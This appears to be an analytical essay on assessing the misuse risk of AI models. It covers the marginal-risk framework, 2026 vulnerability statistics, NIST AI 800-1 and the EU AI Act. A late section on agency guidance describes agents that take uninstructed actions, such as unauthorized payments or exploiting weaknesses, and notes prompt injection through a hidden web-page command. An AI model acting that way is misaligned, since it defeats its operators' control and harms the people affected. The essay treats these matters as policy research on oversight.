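Suppose the company behind the coding assistant had published the weights instead of selling subscriptions. In this invented example, 100 beginners a year try to extort small firms, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50,000, so the existing risk is $100,000 a year. The model raises their success rate to 12%, which brings the harm to $600,000. Easy success attracts imitators, and 300 attempts a year bring the harm to $1.8 million. Small firms respond by using the same model to find their own weak spots, which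 halves the success rate to 6% and the harm to $900,000. The marginal risk is the increase over the existing $100,000, or $800,000 a year. Counting only the uplift in success rate would give $500,000, and leaving out the defenders' response would give $1.7 million.

### Seven earlier studies, six of them incomplete

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework's steps to review earlier research. They identified seven kinds of misuse that people associate with open models, picked one study of each, and scored whether the study covered each step fully, partly or not at all.

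| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defenses | Marginal risk | Ease of defense | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (personalized scam emails) | Full | Part | None | None | Part | None |
| Cyberattacks | Part | None | Part | None | Part | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Part | None | None | Part | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Part | None | None | None |
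| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Part | Part | Part | Part | Full |
| Sexual images made without consent | Full | Part | None | Part | Part | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies identified the threat clearly, but only one gave full evidence that open models made it worse. Gopal and colleagues (2023), for example, warned that people without training could use a model to obtain pandemic-causing pathogens. They didn't compare the model's help with what the same people could find on the internet, or examine how well closed models' safeguards would hold up.

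In the disinformation study, Musser (2023) found that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues object that writing is probably a minor expense next to distribution, which involves maintaining fake profiles and evading moderators. If, for illustration, writing took up a tenth of a propagandist's budget, a model that halved the cost of writing would save only 5% of the total budget.

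A full analysis can show that open models increase risk, as the one complete study did. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, and that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. They explained how a surge in such images would burden the people who search abuse material for real children in danger, and described the shortcomings of each available defense.

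The review is limited because Kapoor and colleagues both chose the studies and scored them, and because a single study can't represent a whole field. They note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that it is insufficient evidence of added risk. Such a study is equally insufficient to show that there is no added risk.

### Two verdicts from February 2024

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases of their own. The first was the automated search for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. Attackers already had an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Skilled attackers had also used automated tools for years, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. But defenders used the same tools, and many companies paid outsiders to report flaws.

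Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer. Programmers routinely look for flaws in code, so a company that monitors its users would struggle to tell attackers from defenders. When the researchers showed the same faulty function to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open model, both spotted the flaw. One function is weak evidence, but the argument about monitoring doesn't depend on it. They expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems. They concluded that the marginal risk of open models was low.

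The second case was sexual images of real people, altered or generated without their consent. This harm was not new either, since people had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Open image models added the option of fine-tuning a model, or training it a little further, on pictures of a specific person. People with no expertise could then use the result. Developers of closed models could block such requests, but users could remove those blocks from open models. Victims already included teenage girls in a Spanish town.

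Defense looked hard because prominent image models could run on an iPhone, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading. Cracking down on models tailored for this purpose and on the distribution of the images was feasible, but some distribution channels are anonymous or encrypted. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk.

Much of the difference between the verdicts comes from what a potential victim can do. A software company can run the attacker's tool on its own code before an attacker does, but someone whose photographs are online has no comparable defense.

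Both cases specify the attacker less precisely than the first step would suggest. The vulnerability case names individual hackers, small groups and states but gives one verdict for all three, although a hobbyist and a state agency with its own research staff would hardly gain the same amount. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that risk assessments routinely leave assumptions about the attacker implicit. Zhang proposes committing to a complete attacker profile before testing starts, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

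### Vulnerability detection in 2026

The verdict of low marginal risk rested on three stated assumptions: defenders would continue to have better access to the best detection tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved enormously since then, so 2026 is a good time to test these assumptions.

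By mid-November 2026, the organizations that assign identifiers to software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the figures, thinks researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, exceeding its previous record of 1,261 for an entire year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). In each month, attackers were already exploiting only one of the flaws.

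The assumption about access held up well, at least for discovery. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. In Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping research more than exploitation for the time being. These counts can't include flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. But if attackers were building up large private stocks, they would probably use more flaws before publication. By VulnCheck's count, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication instead fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

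The evidence on investment is more mixed, because finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws detected on their systems that were already on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and that fixing took longer than before (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Volunteers are also under strain. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now accept reports of minor and medium flaws only in public, so that more people can help with them (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Defenders have used AI to find flaws, as Kapoor and colleagues hoped, but have not made a matching effort to fix them.

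The third assumption, about the balance between attack and defense, is the hardest to judge. The most quoted figure, the share of flaws that attackers exploit, has stayed at about 1.4% by VulnCheck's count, which Cornelißen also reports. But harm to victims depends on the number of exploited flaws, not the share, and because the total has grown so much, 1.4% now amounts to 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. For 2025, CyberScoop reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 422 of the flaws published that year, while VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 flaws of any age that attackers were first seen exploiting that year. Depending on which count is comparable to the 2026 figure, the number has grown by about half or more than tripled, with seven weeks of the year still to go.

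The share of published flaws that are exploited is an unreliable statistic. The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organizations are now allowed to issue identifiers, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate the share. It could stay steady even while exploitation worsens.

Attackers have also become faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This may be because attackers find it easier to have AI locate a flaw by comparing a program before and after a fix than to search for unknown flaws, according to a report by Google's threat-intelligence group that Greig (2026) covered in *Google*. If so, each flaw that defenders discover helps companies that install fixes within days but endangers those that take months. The damage could be serious, since half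 of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, as Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

On this evidence, the first assumption held, the second held for finding flaws but not for fixing them, and the third looks doubtful for slow defenders. The verdict is harder to check because it concerned the difference that open models make, and none of these counts separates attackers who used an open model from those who used a closed model or no model.

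### One release, several baselines

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to increase or reduce risk. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

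| Baseline | Change in the hacking score | Decision that the comparison informs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with the material left in | −9.5 points | Whether to remove the material |
| Moonshot's previous model | +48 points | Whether to replace the old model with the new one |
| The best model that attackers can already download | Depends on rivals' releases | Whether to publish the weights at all |
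| The same model, available only through Moonshot's own service | None, but the company can monitor and block users | Whether to publish the weights or sell access |

Moonshot can fairly say that the removal made the model less dangerous than it would have been. It eliminated 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. But the release should be judged against the tools that attackers would have had if Moonshot had kept the weights private, not against the 90.5% version, which no attacker ever had. The predecessor is a good stand-in for those tools only if nobody else had published anything better.

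Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including hypothetical ones. One of their examples compares an open release with a restricted one, so the analyst has to check how well the restrictions work instead of assuming that a closed model is safe. For Kimi, that comparison would have to include retraining, because someone with the weights can try to restore the missing material and may recover the 9.5 points.

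A difference in test scores also doesn't directly measure marginal risk. A jump from 33% to 81% on a set of hacking exercises doesn't mean that a beginner's chance of successfully attacking a real accounting firm rises by 48 points, and the scores don't measure how many beginners will try.

### How small increases add up

A baseline that moves with each release causes a different problem, because risk can accumulate even when every model meets the limit. Suppose a regulator lets a developer publish a model if it adds no more than 3 percentage points to a beginner's chance of success, compared with the models already available. If five successive releases each add 2 points, all five are allowed, but together they raise the beginner's chance by 10 points.

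| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 8% | 10% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |

All five releases pass the marginal-risk test, although together they raise the beginner's chance of success from 2% to 12%. A single release with the same effect would have failed badly. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the five releases can come from five companies, each of which can truthfully say that it added very little. Some developers' safety policies allow the same gradual increase in risk because they take rivals' releases into account.

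One reply is to fix the baseline at a certain date. Measured against the original 2%, the second release adds 4 points and fails. But over time, a fixed baseline stops describing any real choice. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, a developer that holds back its own prevents little harm. Measurement also gets harder, because fewer test subjects still work as people did before the first release.

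Another reply is to cap the total. If the regulator decided that no release may take the beginner's chance above 8%, the first three would pass and the fourth would fail. Unlike a fixed baseline, a cap takes account of progress in defense, since better backups at small firms would lower the beginner's chance and allow another release. But whoever publishes first uses up the allowance, and no existing body has the authority to divide it among competing companies in different countries.

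A defender of marginal analysis could also blame the rule's allowance, which treats any increase under 3 points as zero. If the regulator counted every 2-point increase as a harm and weighed it against the benefits of that release, five releases would count as five times the harm of one and would need enough benefits to justify it. This seems right as long as each increase does about the same damage. The argument fails when a defense has a breaking point, as with police who can investigate only so many cases, because the fifth increase may then do far more harm than the first.

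Kapoor and colleagues do not set a limit per release, so the objection applies to rules that others might build on their framework. Any such rule would require developers to agree on a baseline. Zhang, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish.

### From marginal risk to a decision

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework is not a complete method for deciding on a release. Its six steps produce an estimate of added harm but not of benefits. The paper lists some benefits of open models elsewhere: programmers can adapt them to languages such as Thai, hospitals can use them without sending patient data to another company, and outside researchers can study how they work. Two releases with the same marginal risk may therefore deserve different decisions, but the framework has no method for weighing this risk against the benefits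 or estimating what is lost by withholding a model.

Kapoor and colleagues advise governments to fund research first, and to consider further measures once researchers have reduced the uncertainty and shown that the marginal risk is significant. NIST has since taken up the idea of marginal risk in its guidance on misuse. The paper's advice puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected. But publishing weights can't be undone, and the paper's second case illustrates the danger. By the time the evidence on sexual images was clear, the models were running on people's phones, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the misuse of those models to continue whatever safeguards later ones had.

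Staged release avoids some of this. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest. It looked for misuse along the way, found none, and published the largest. A developer that does this can stop partway, although what it learns from a small model may not hold for a large one.

The paper that proposes the framework describes two other limits. First, some defenses need cooperation that no analysis can bring about. To reduce sexual images made without consent, for example, model developers would have to work with social media companies and the sites that host tailored models. Second, because the framework starts by naming a threat, it can't be used to assess a danger that nobody has thought of. A property list has a slight advantage there, because an assessor can work through it without an attacker in mind.

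## NIST's trustworthiness framework and its separate misuse guidance

NIST, whose AI Risk Management Framework lists the seven trustworthiness characteristics, has also written guidance that starts from attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) was the first public draft of NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidelines for developers of powerful general-purpose models. The institute, then part of NIST, presented the draft as building on the framework. The draft used the framework's four functions, calling on developers to "map, measure, manage, and govern" the risk of misuse. The institute dropped that wording from the much longer second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). In that draft, it suggests that developers consider the guidance and the framework together but doesn't explain how.

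### Where an attacker profile could enter the four functions

An organization can add an attacker profile to any of the framework's functions. The table shows how the company behind the coding assistant could do this with a profile of the beginner who wants to extort a small firm.

| Function | What the organization does | Where the attacker profile could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk to accept | Staff keep a short list of attackers and decide how much added risk from each is acceptable |
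| Map | Establishes the context of use and makes an initial decision on whether to proceed | The beginner joins the list of expected users, along with a baseline |
| Measure | Tests the system | Testers compare people of the beginner's skill with and without the assistant |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and acts on them | The company picks a safeguard that would stop the beginner, then estimates the uplift again |

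Map is the most important function in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because the other functions depend on what the organization records there. An entry such as "criminals" is too vague to test against. NIST AI 800-1 recommends including the details that would make such an entry specific enough.

### The objectives of NIST AI 800-1

The guidance covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, such as cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and sexual images of children. Citing Kapoor and colleagues, the U.S. AI Safety Institute limited the guidance to marginal risk and set out seven objectives.

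Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse before training the model. The developer forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use, then writes a list of threat profiles. Each profile names the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model could help with each task, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal group and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently. For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of misuse relative to what attackers can already do with existing tools. The estimate should also consider how many such attackers exist and what other obstacles they face.

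Listing the chain of tasks is useful because a model may help with only one of them. Suppose the beginner has to get into the firm's network (a 50% chance), adapt the scripts to work there (8%), and finish before anyone notices (50%). Multiplying these gives the 2% baseline from the earlier example. The assistant raises the chance of adapting the scripts to 48%, which raises the total to 12%. Even an assistant that always adapted the scripts successfully could raise the total only to 25%, because most attempts would still fail at one of the other two tasks.

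Under Objective 2, the developer plans which safeguards each dangerous ability would require. It considers their costs and benefits, its own tolerance for risk, and the time and staff they would take.

Objective 3 concerns theft of the model. Theft is an attack on the system, but the developer judges it by what the thief could do with the model afterward. If safety depends on keeping the weights secret, the developer should adjust or halt development until it can prevent theft. NIST distinguishes this unauthorized access from unauthorized use, in which someone with legitimate access pursues a forbidden purpose. The beginner with a paid subscription, who had no row in the STRIDE table, falls under unauthorized use.

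For Objective 4, the developer measures the risk. It can start with automated tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It also hires a red team, which plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards. The developer compares the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attacker in the profile. If the team is weaker, the developer can give it more access or split the task into easier pieces. Any substitute task should be at least as easy as the real attack, because failure at a harder task would be weak evidence that the real attack would fail.

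Objective 5 is to mitigate the risk before release, and it includes the release decision. The last two objectives are to monitor and respond to misuse and to disclose how the developer manages the risk. They include rewards for people who report flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, and regular public reports. The institute also encourages developers to share threat profiles, which would help with Shostack's worry that each team will imagine a different attacker.

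### Hackers and weapon makers in the appendices

The appendix on cyber misuse groups attackers by motivation and sophistication, since no developer could describe every hacker individually. It then lists three ways a model could increase the harm they do. In the formula for expected harm, automation raises the number of attempts by letting each attacker attempt more attacks, accessibility raises it by letting more people try, and "attainment" raises each attempt's chance of success.

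The U.S. AI Safety Institute works through an example of automation. Suppose a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes only 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion:

**marginal risk = 1.25 × baseline − baseline = 0.25 × baseline**

If a type of crime cost victims a hypothetical $40 million a year, the model would add $10 million. The institute warns that harm is unlikely to rise exactly in proportion. The increase could be smaller if attackers run out of easy targets, or larger if cheaper attacks lead more people to try.

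How reliable a model has to be to help an attacker also depends on the attack. Someone who can test an attack on their own computer can use a model that succeeds 10% of the time, because 20 independent tries give an 88% chance of at least one success. The same model would be of little use against a closely monitored target, where the first failure may alert the defenders.

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse has the most detailed attacker profiles. It distinguishes states from three kinds of non-state attackers: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can compare them by scientific experience, available time, access to materials, and ability to use a model and get around its safeguards.

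Attackers face technical, operational and motivational barriers. A model can make up for missing knowledge more easily than for missing equipment. It may also weaken the motivational barrier by making a complicated project look manageable, an effect that a test of technical ability would miss. The most capable attackers may gain the least, since a model can add little for a professional laboratory that could already succeed without it.

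The profile then guides the choice of safeguards. Basic access restrictions and identity checks may keep out an unsophisticated attacker, so a developer may need the strictest security for its model weights only if it expects a well-resourced attacker. Developers seldom know much about people who want to make weapons, so NIST expects government agencies to supply threat profiles and developers to contribute their knowledge of the models. It also concedes that the small number of past attacks makes a baseline hard to estimate.

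### From a threat profile to a release decision

Under Objective 5, the developer adds safeguards, checks that they work and estimates the misuse risk that remains. If it can't manage that risk adequately, it should decide whether to modify or delay the release. It might add safeguards, take time to improve the estimate, or give fewer people access. The institute also suggests a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning about the model after its release. The developer then documents why the remaining risk is within its tolerance.

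The 2024 draft was stricter than the 2025 draft. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended setting a risk threshold for each threat profile and listed canceling a release as an option, alongside modifying or delaying it. The 2025 draft instead recommends matching anticipated abilities to safeguards, and no longer mentions cancellation in that passage.

In the coding assistant example, this could change whether the company publishes the weights. Suppose the company had set a threshold of $500,000 a year in added harm. The earlier estimate of $800,000 would rule out publishing, but it assumed that imitators would triple the number of attempts. Without them, the added harm would be $200,000 and the company could publish, so the decision depends on how many people will copy a crime that has only just appeared.

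Under the 2025 draft, the company could decide in advance that a model able to adapt scripts to unfamiliar networks needs a check on who controls the network. It can test for that ability before release, but it can't enforce the check once people run the model on their own machines, so it would sell access and keep the weights private. This plan is easier to follow than a dollar limit. Still, the company decides how much residual risk to tolerate, so two companies with identical findings could make opposite decisions and both follow the guidance.

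### Doubts about the estimates

Two groups that commented on the 2024 draft doubted that developers could estimate misuse risk well enough. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, considered risk estimates too unreliable for developers to decide releases by comparing them with a threshold. They preferred capability thresholds, which developers can check more reliably. Under this approach, a model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release. Risk estimates would mainly help developers decide where to set those levels.

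This is an improvement, because the developer no longer has to guess the number of imitators before each release. But the developer had to make the same guess when setting the capability threshold, so a bad threat model can still produce a bad rule. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they call risk thresholds "more principled" and recommend using both risk and capability thresholds.

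The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, went further in its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), stating that it was "not confident" that developers could follow the recommendations effectively, given the current understanding of AI systems and threat modeling. It also doubted capability tests, because an AI system that can't exploit one class of software flaw may still exploit another, especially if an attacker gives it the right documentation. MIRI therefore warned against a false sense of security and argued that great uncertainty about a powerful model may be a reason not to release it widely.

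MIRI nevertheless wanted numerical limits, which outsiders would set or approve. Its example was a promise not to deploy a model if there is more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that deployment would lead to more than 1,000 deaths. It admitted that nobody has a good method for telling whether a release exceeds such a limit. For the most severe risks, it asked for an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

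MIRI's objection probably deserves more weight when a model can do something new. There is no record of how people misuse the new capability, so a precise estimate would be mostly guesswork. If a new model differs little from one that people have used for a year, the developer can check its threat profiles against actual misuse of the older model.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented in that first round. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The institute added the two appendices on particular kinds of misuse and another on measurement, stressed marginal risk, and made the guidance more useful for open-model developers and for other companies in the supply chain. The removal of risk thresholds isn't on the list, so it is unclear whether GovAI's comment had any influence. Like part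 of GovAI's proposal, the new practice matches abilities to safeguards, but it doesn't require a stated level at which the safeguards become necessary.

The 2025 draft partly addresses MIRI's concerns. It calls methods for managing misuse "still nascent" and safeguards "often brittle". It also suggests that developers compare past risk assessments with the actual effects of similar models. It recommends a larger margin of safety when uncertainty is greater, but does not specify how large the margin should be or when a developer knows too little to release the model at all.

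### Matching the objectives to the framework

Although the 2025 draft no longer uses the four functions, its objectives still fit them fairly well.

| Objective in NIST AI 800-1 | Closest function | What it adds about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Map | Who they are, which tasks they face and what they can do already |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Govern and Manage | Which safeguards each dangerous ability would require |
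| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access | Manage | What a thief or insider could do with the model |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Measure | How the testers compare with the attacker |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Manage | How much risk remains with the safeguards on |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Measure and Manage | What attackers do after release |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Govern | Threat profiles that other developers can use |

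A developer could therefore follow both documents in a single process. The developer would still need the framework for most of the trustworthiness characteristics, because the misuse guidance has no tests for fairness or explainability and discusses users' privacy mainly as a limit on monitoring. The 2024 draft of the guidance explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). The 2025 draft excludes accidental harm in general, although its chemical and biological appendix suggests that developers might also consider careless researchers.

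The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, found these limits understandable. CDT's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* notes that the second draft doesn't help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination, but that no single document could practically cover every risk. It adds that planning ahead, testing and monitoring help against many other harms. The procedures do help in this way, but the tests themselves help less, since a red team that plays an extortionist isn't looking for bias.

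The documents are hardest to combine when a safeguard shuts out honest users, such as the volunteer at the village school. Under Objective 2, the developer considers the downsides of its safeguards, while the framework covers who bears them. A developer that assigns the two documents to separate teams may not notice the conflict until after the release.

CDT also wanted more independent experts, including social scientists, because a threat profile needs evidence about how criminals behave as well as what a model can do. The 2024 draft advised developers to rely on independent outsiders for red teams, but the 2025 draft treats independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team.

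### New names and a national-security remit

NIST released the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 on January 15, 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. The comment period ran until March 15, but NIST appears not to have finalized the document by March 2026. Slides that NIST (2026) presented that month cover later documents in the series, on automated evaluations (800-2), statistical models (800-3) and monitoring after deployment (800-4), but don't mention 800-1.

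By then the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its stated priorities were to spread the use of American AI at home and abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. It tested models for abilities useful in cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and led a task force that included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the defense, energy and homeland security departments. Agreements with leading developers also gave it access to models before release.

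This testing covers much of what Objective 4 recommends, and the government experts who do it know more about attackers than a developer does. But according to the NIST slides, a different part of the agency, the Information Technology Laboratory, is responsible for measuring trustworthiness, so NIST now separates the two methods by office as well as by document.

The framework is also due to change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revision as future work. Of these topics, misinformation is the most closely connected with attackers, since some people spread it deliberately. The White House did not tell NIST to add attacker profiles or baselines.

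The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects on NASA.

### The unpublished White House framework

The White House has also produced a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The underlying order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House announced on August 3, 2026 that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or a starting date (Wang, 2026,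 *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The document was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on the delay. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

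Without the document, outsiders can't tell whether the tests assume a particular attacker, what baseline they use, or what result would lead the government to object to a release. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed threat profile could help an attacker, but NIST AI 800-1 shows how to limit that secrecy. Its chemical and biological appendix recommends caution with detailed scenarios and risk estimates, while treating the general method, broad categories of attackers and criteria for choosing scenarios as suitable for publication. The White House could disclose that much about hacking tests without giving hackers practical help.

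### Incidents that nobody ordered

In October 2026, CAISSI published guidance on a danger that involves no attacker, together with NSA and CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian networks and infrastructure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

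The definition deliberately leaves out attacks. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent makes an unauthorized payment without being told to, the event qualifies. The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, though it may also break into someone else's computers.

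A developer could complete every threat profile in NIST AI 800-1 and still miss the risk of an agent exceeding its instructions, because each profile begins with a person or group that wants to cause harm. The 2025 draft's definition of a dual-use model, taken from the revoked executive order, includes models that could help evade human control through deception, but the draft's objectives only address people who misuse such models. A developer is more likely to catch the problem by assessing the seven trustworthiness characteristics, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is unreliable and, in many settings, unsafe.

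NIST, NSA and CISA have no attacker to profile, so they start from what the agent can access. They advise operators to limit each agent to the information, systems and tools its task requires, restrict its network access, and build a way to stop it quickly. Operators should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Security teams take similar precautions against human intruders, and these work even when nobody knows what the intruder wants.

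## Two methods in one law: the EU AI Act and its code of practice

NIST publishes its trustworthiness framework and its misuse guidance as separate, voluntary documents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts both methods into one binding law. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, to have certain properties, and it requires developers of very capable general-purpose models to work out how their models could cause large-scale harm and reduce that risk. A model here means the trained component and a system means a product that contains it, so a hiring tool built on a very capable model involves both sets of duties. The Act calls the company that develops and markets a model or system its provider, and an organization that uses a system its deployer.

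### What a high-risk system must be

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and Recital 66 lists them in one sentence (Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act).

| Article | Requirement | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | A process |
| 10 | Quality and relevance of data sets | A property of the data |
| 11 and 12 | Technical documentation and record-keeping | Records |
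| 13 | Transparency and information for deployers | A property of the system |
| 14 | Human oversight | A property of the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Three properties of the system |

Most of this resembles ALTAI, the voluntary checklist that preceded the Act. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also protect it from "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance, for example by poisoning the training data or crafting inputs that fool the model. This requirement covers attacks on the system, but not a paying customer who uses it for a bad purpose. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal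 shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding one for general-purpose models.

Misuse comes in through Article 9. On the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the process has four steps:

- (a) identify the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse"
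- (c) evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after release
- (d) adopt measures against the risks from step (a)

Suppose a recruiter asks a hiring tool to guess which applicants are likely to have children soon. The provider must evaluate this risk under step (b), but step (d) requires measures only against the risks from step (a), which covers intended use. A later paragraph, however, requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks from all the steps as far as technically feasible. The broader duty seems the better reading, since evaluating misuse would achieve little if providers could then ignore it. Even so, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

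The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System* gives a malicious actor as an example of someone who uses a system outside its intended purpose. Article 9 doesn't require a profile of that person or a baseline, but it does require providers to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer. An attacker profile includes these traits too, but Article 9 applies them to the honest customer.

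### A ban that anticipates misuse

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added a rule on attacks carried out with an AI system. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps made for this purpose, as well as any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

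When judging whether its safeguards are adequate, the provider must consider people who get around them "without significant technical modification". This is a rough attacker profile that includes someone who rewords a prompt, but probably not someone who retrains an open-weight model on photographs of a classmate, the case that worried Kapoor and colleagues. If people do get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system.

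The ban has no baseline, so a provider can't defend itself by showing that ten other apps already produce the same images. This avoids the problem of small increases adding up, but it only makes sense for a harm lawmakers want to prohibit outright.

### Duties for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the products that use them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider has four duties:

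- evaluate the model, including by attacking it
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders

None of these duties requires the model to be accurate, fair or explainable. The article leaves the method for assessing systemic risks to a code of practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the default way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

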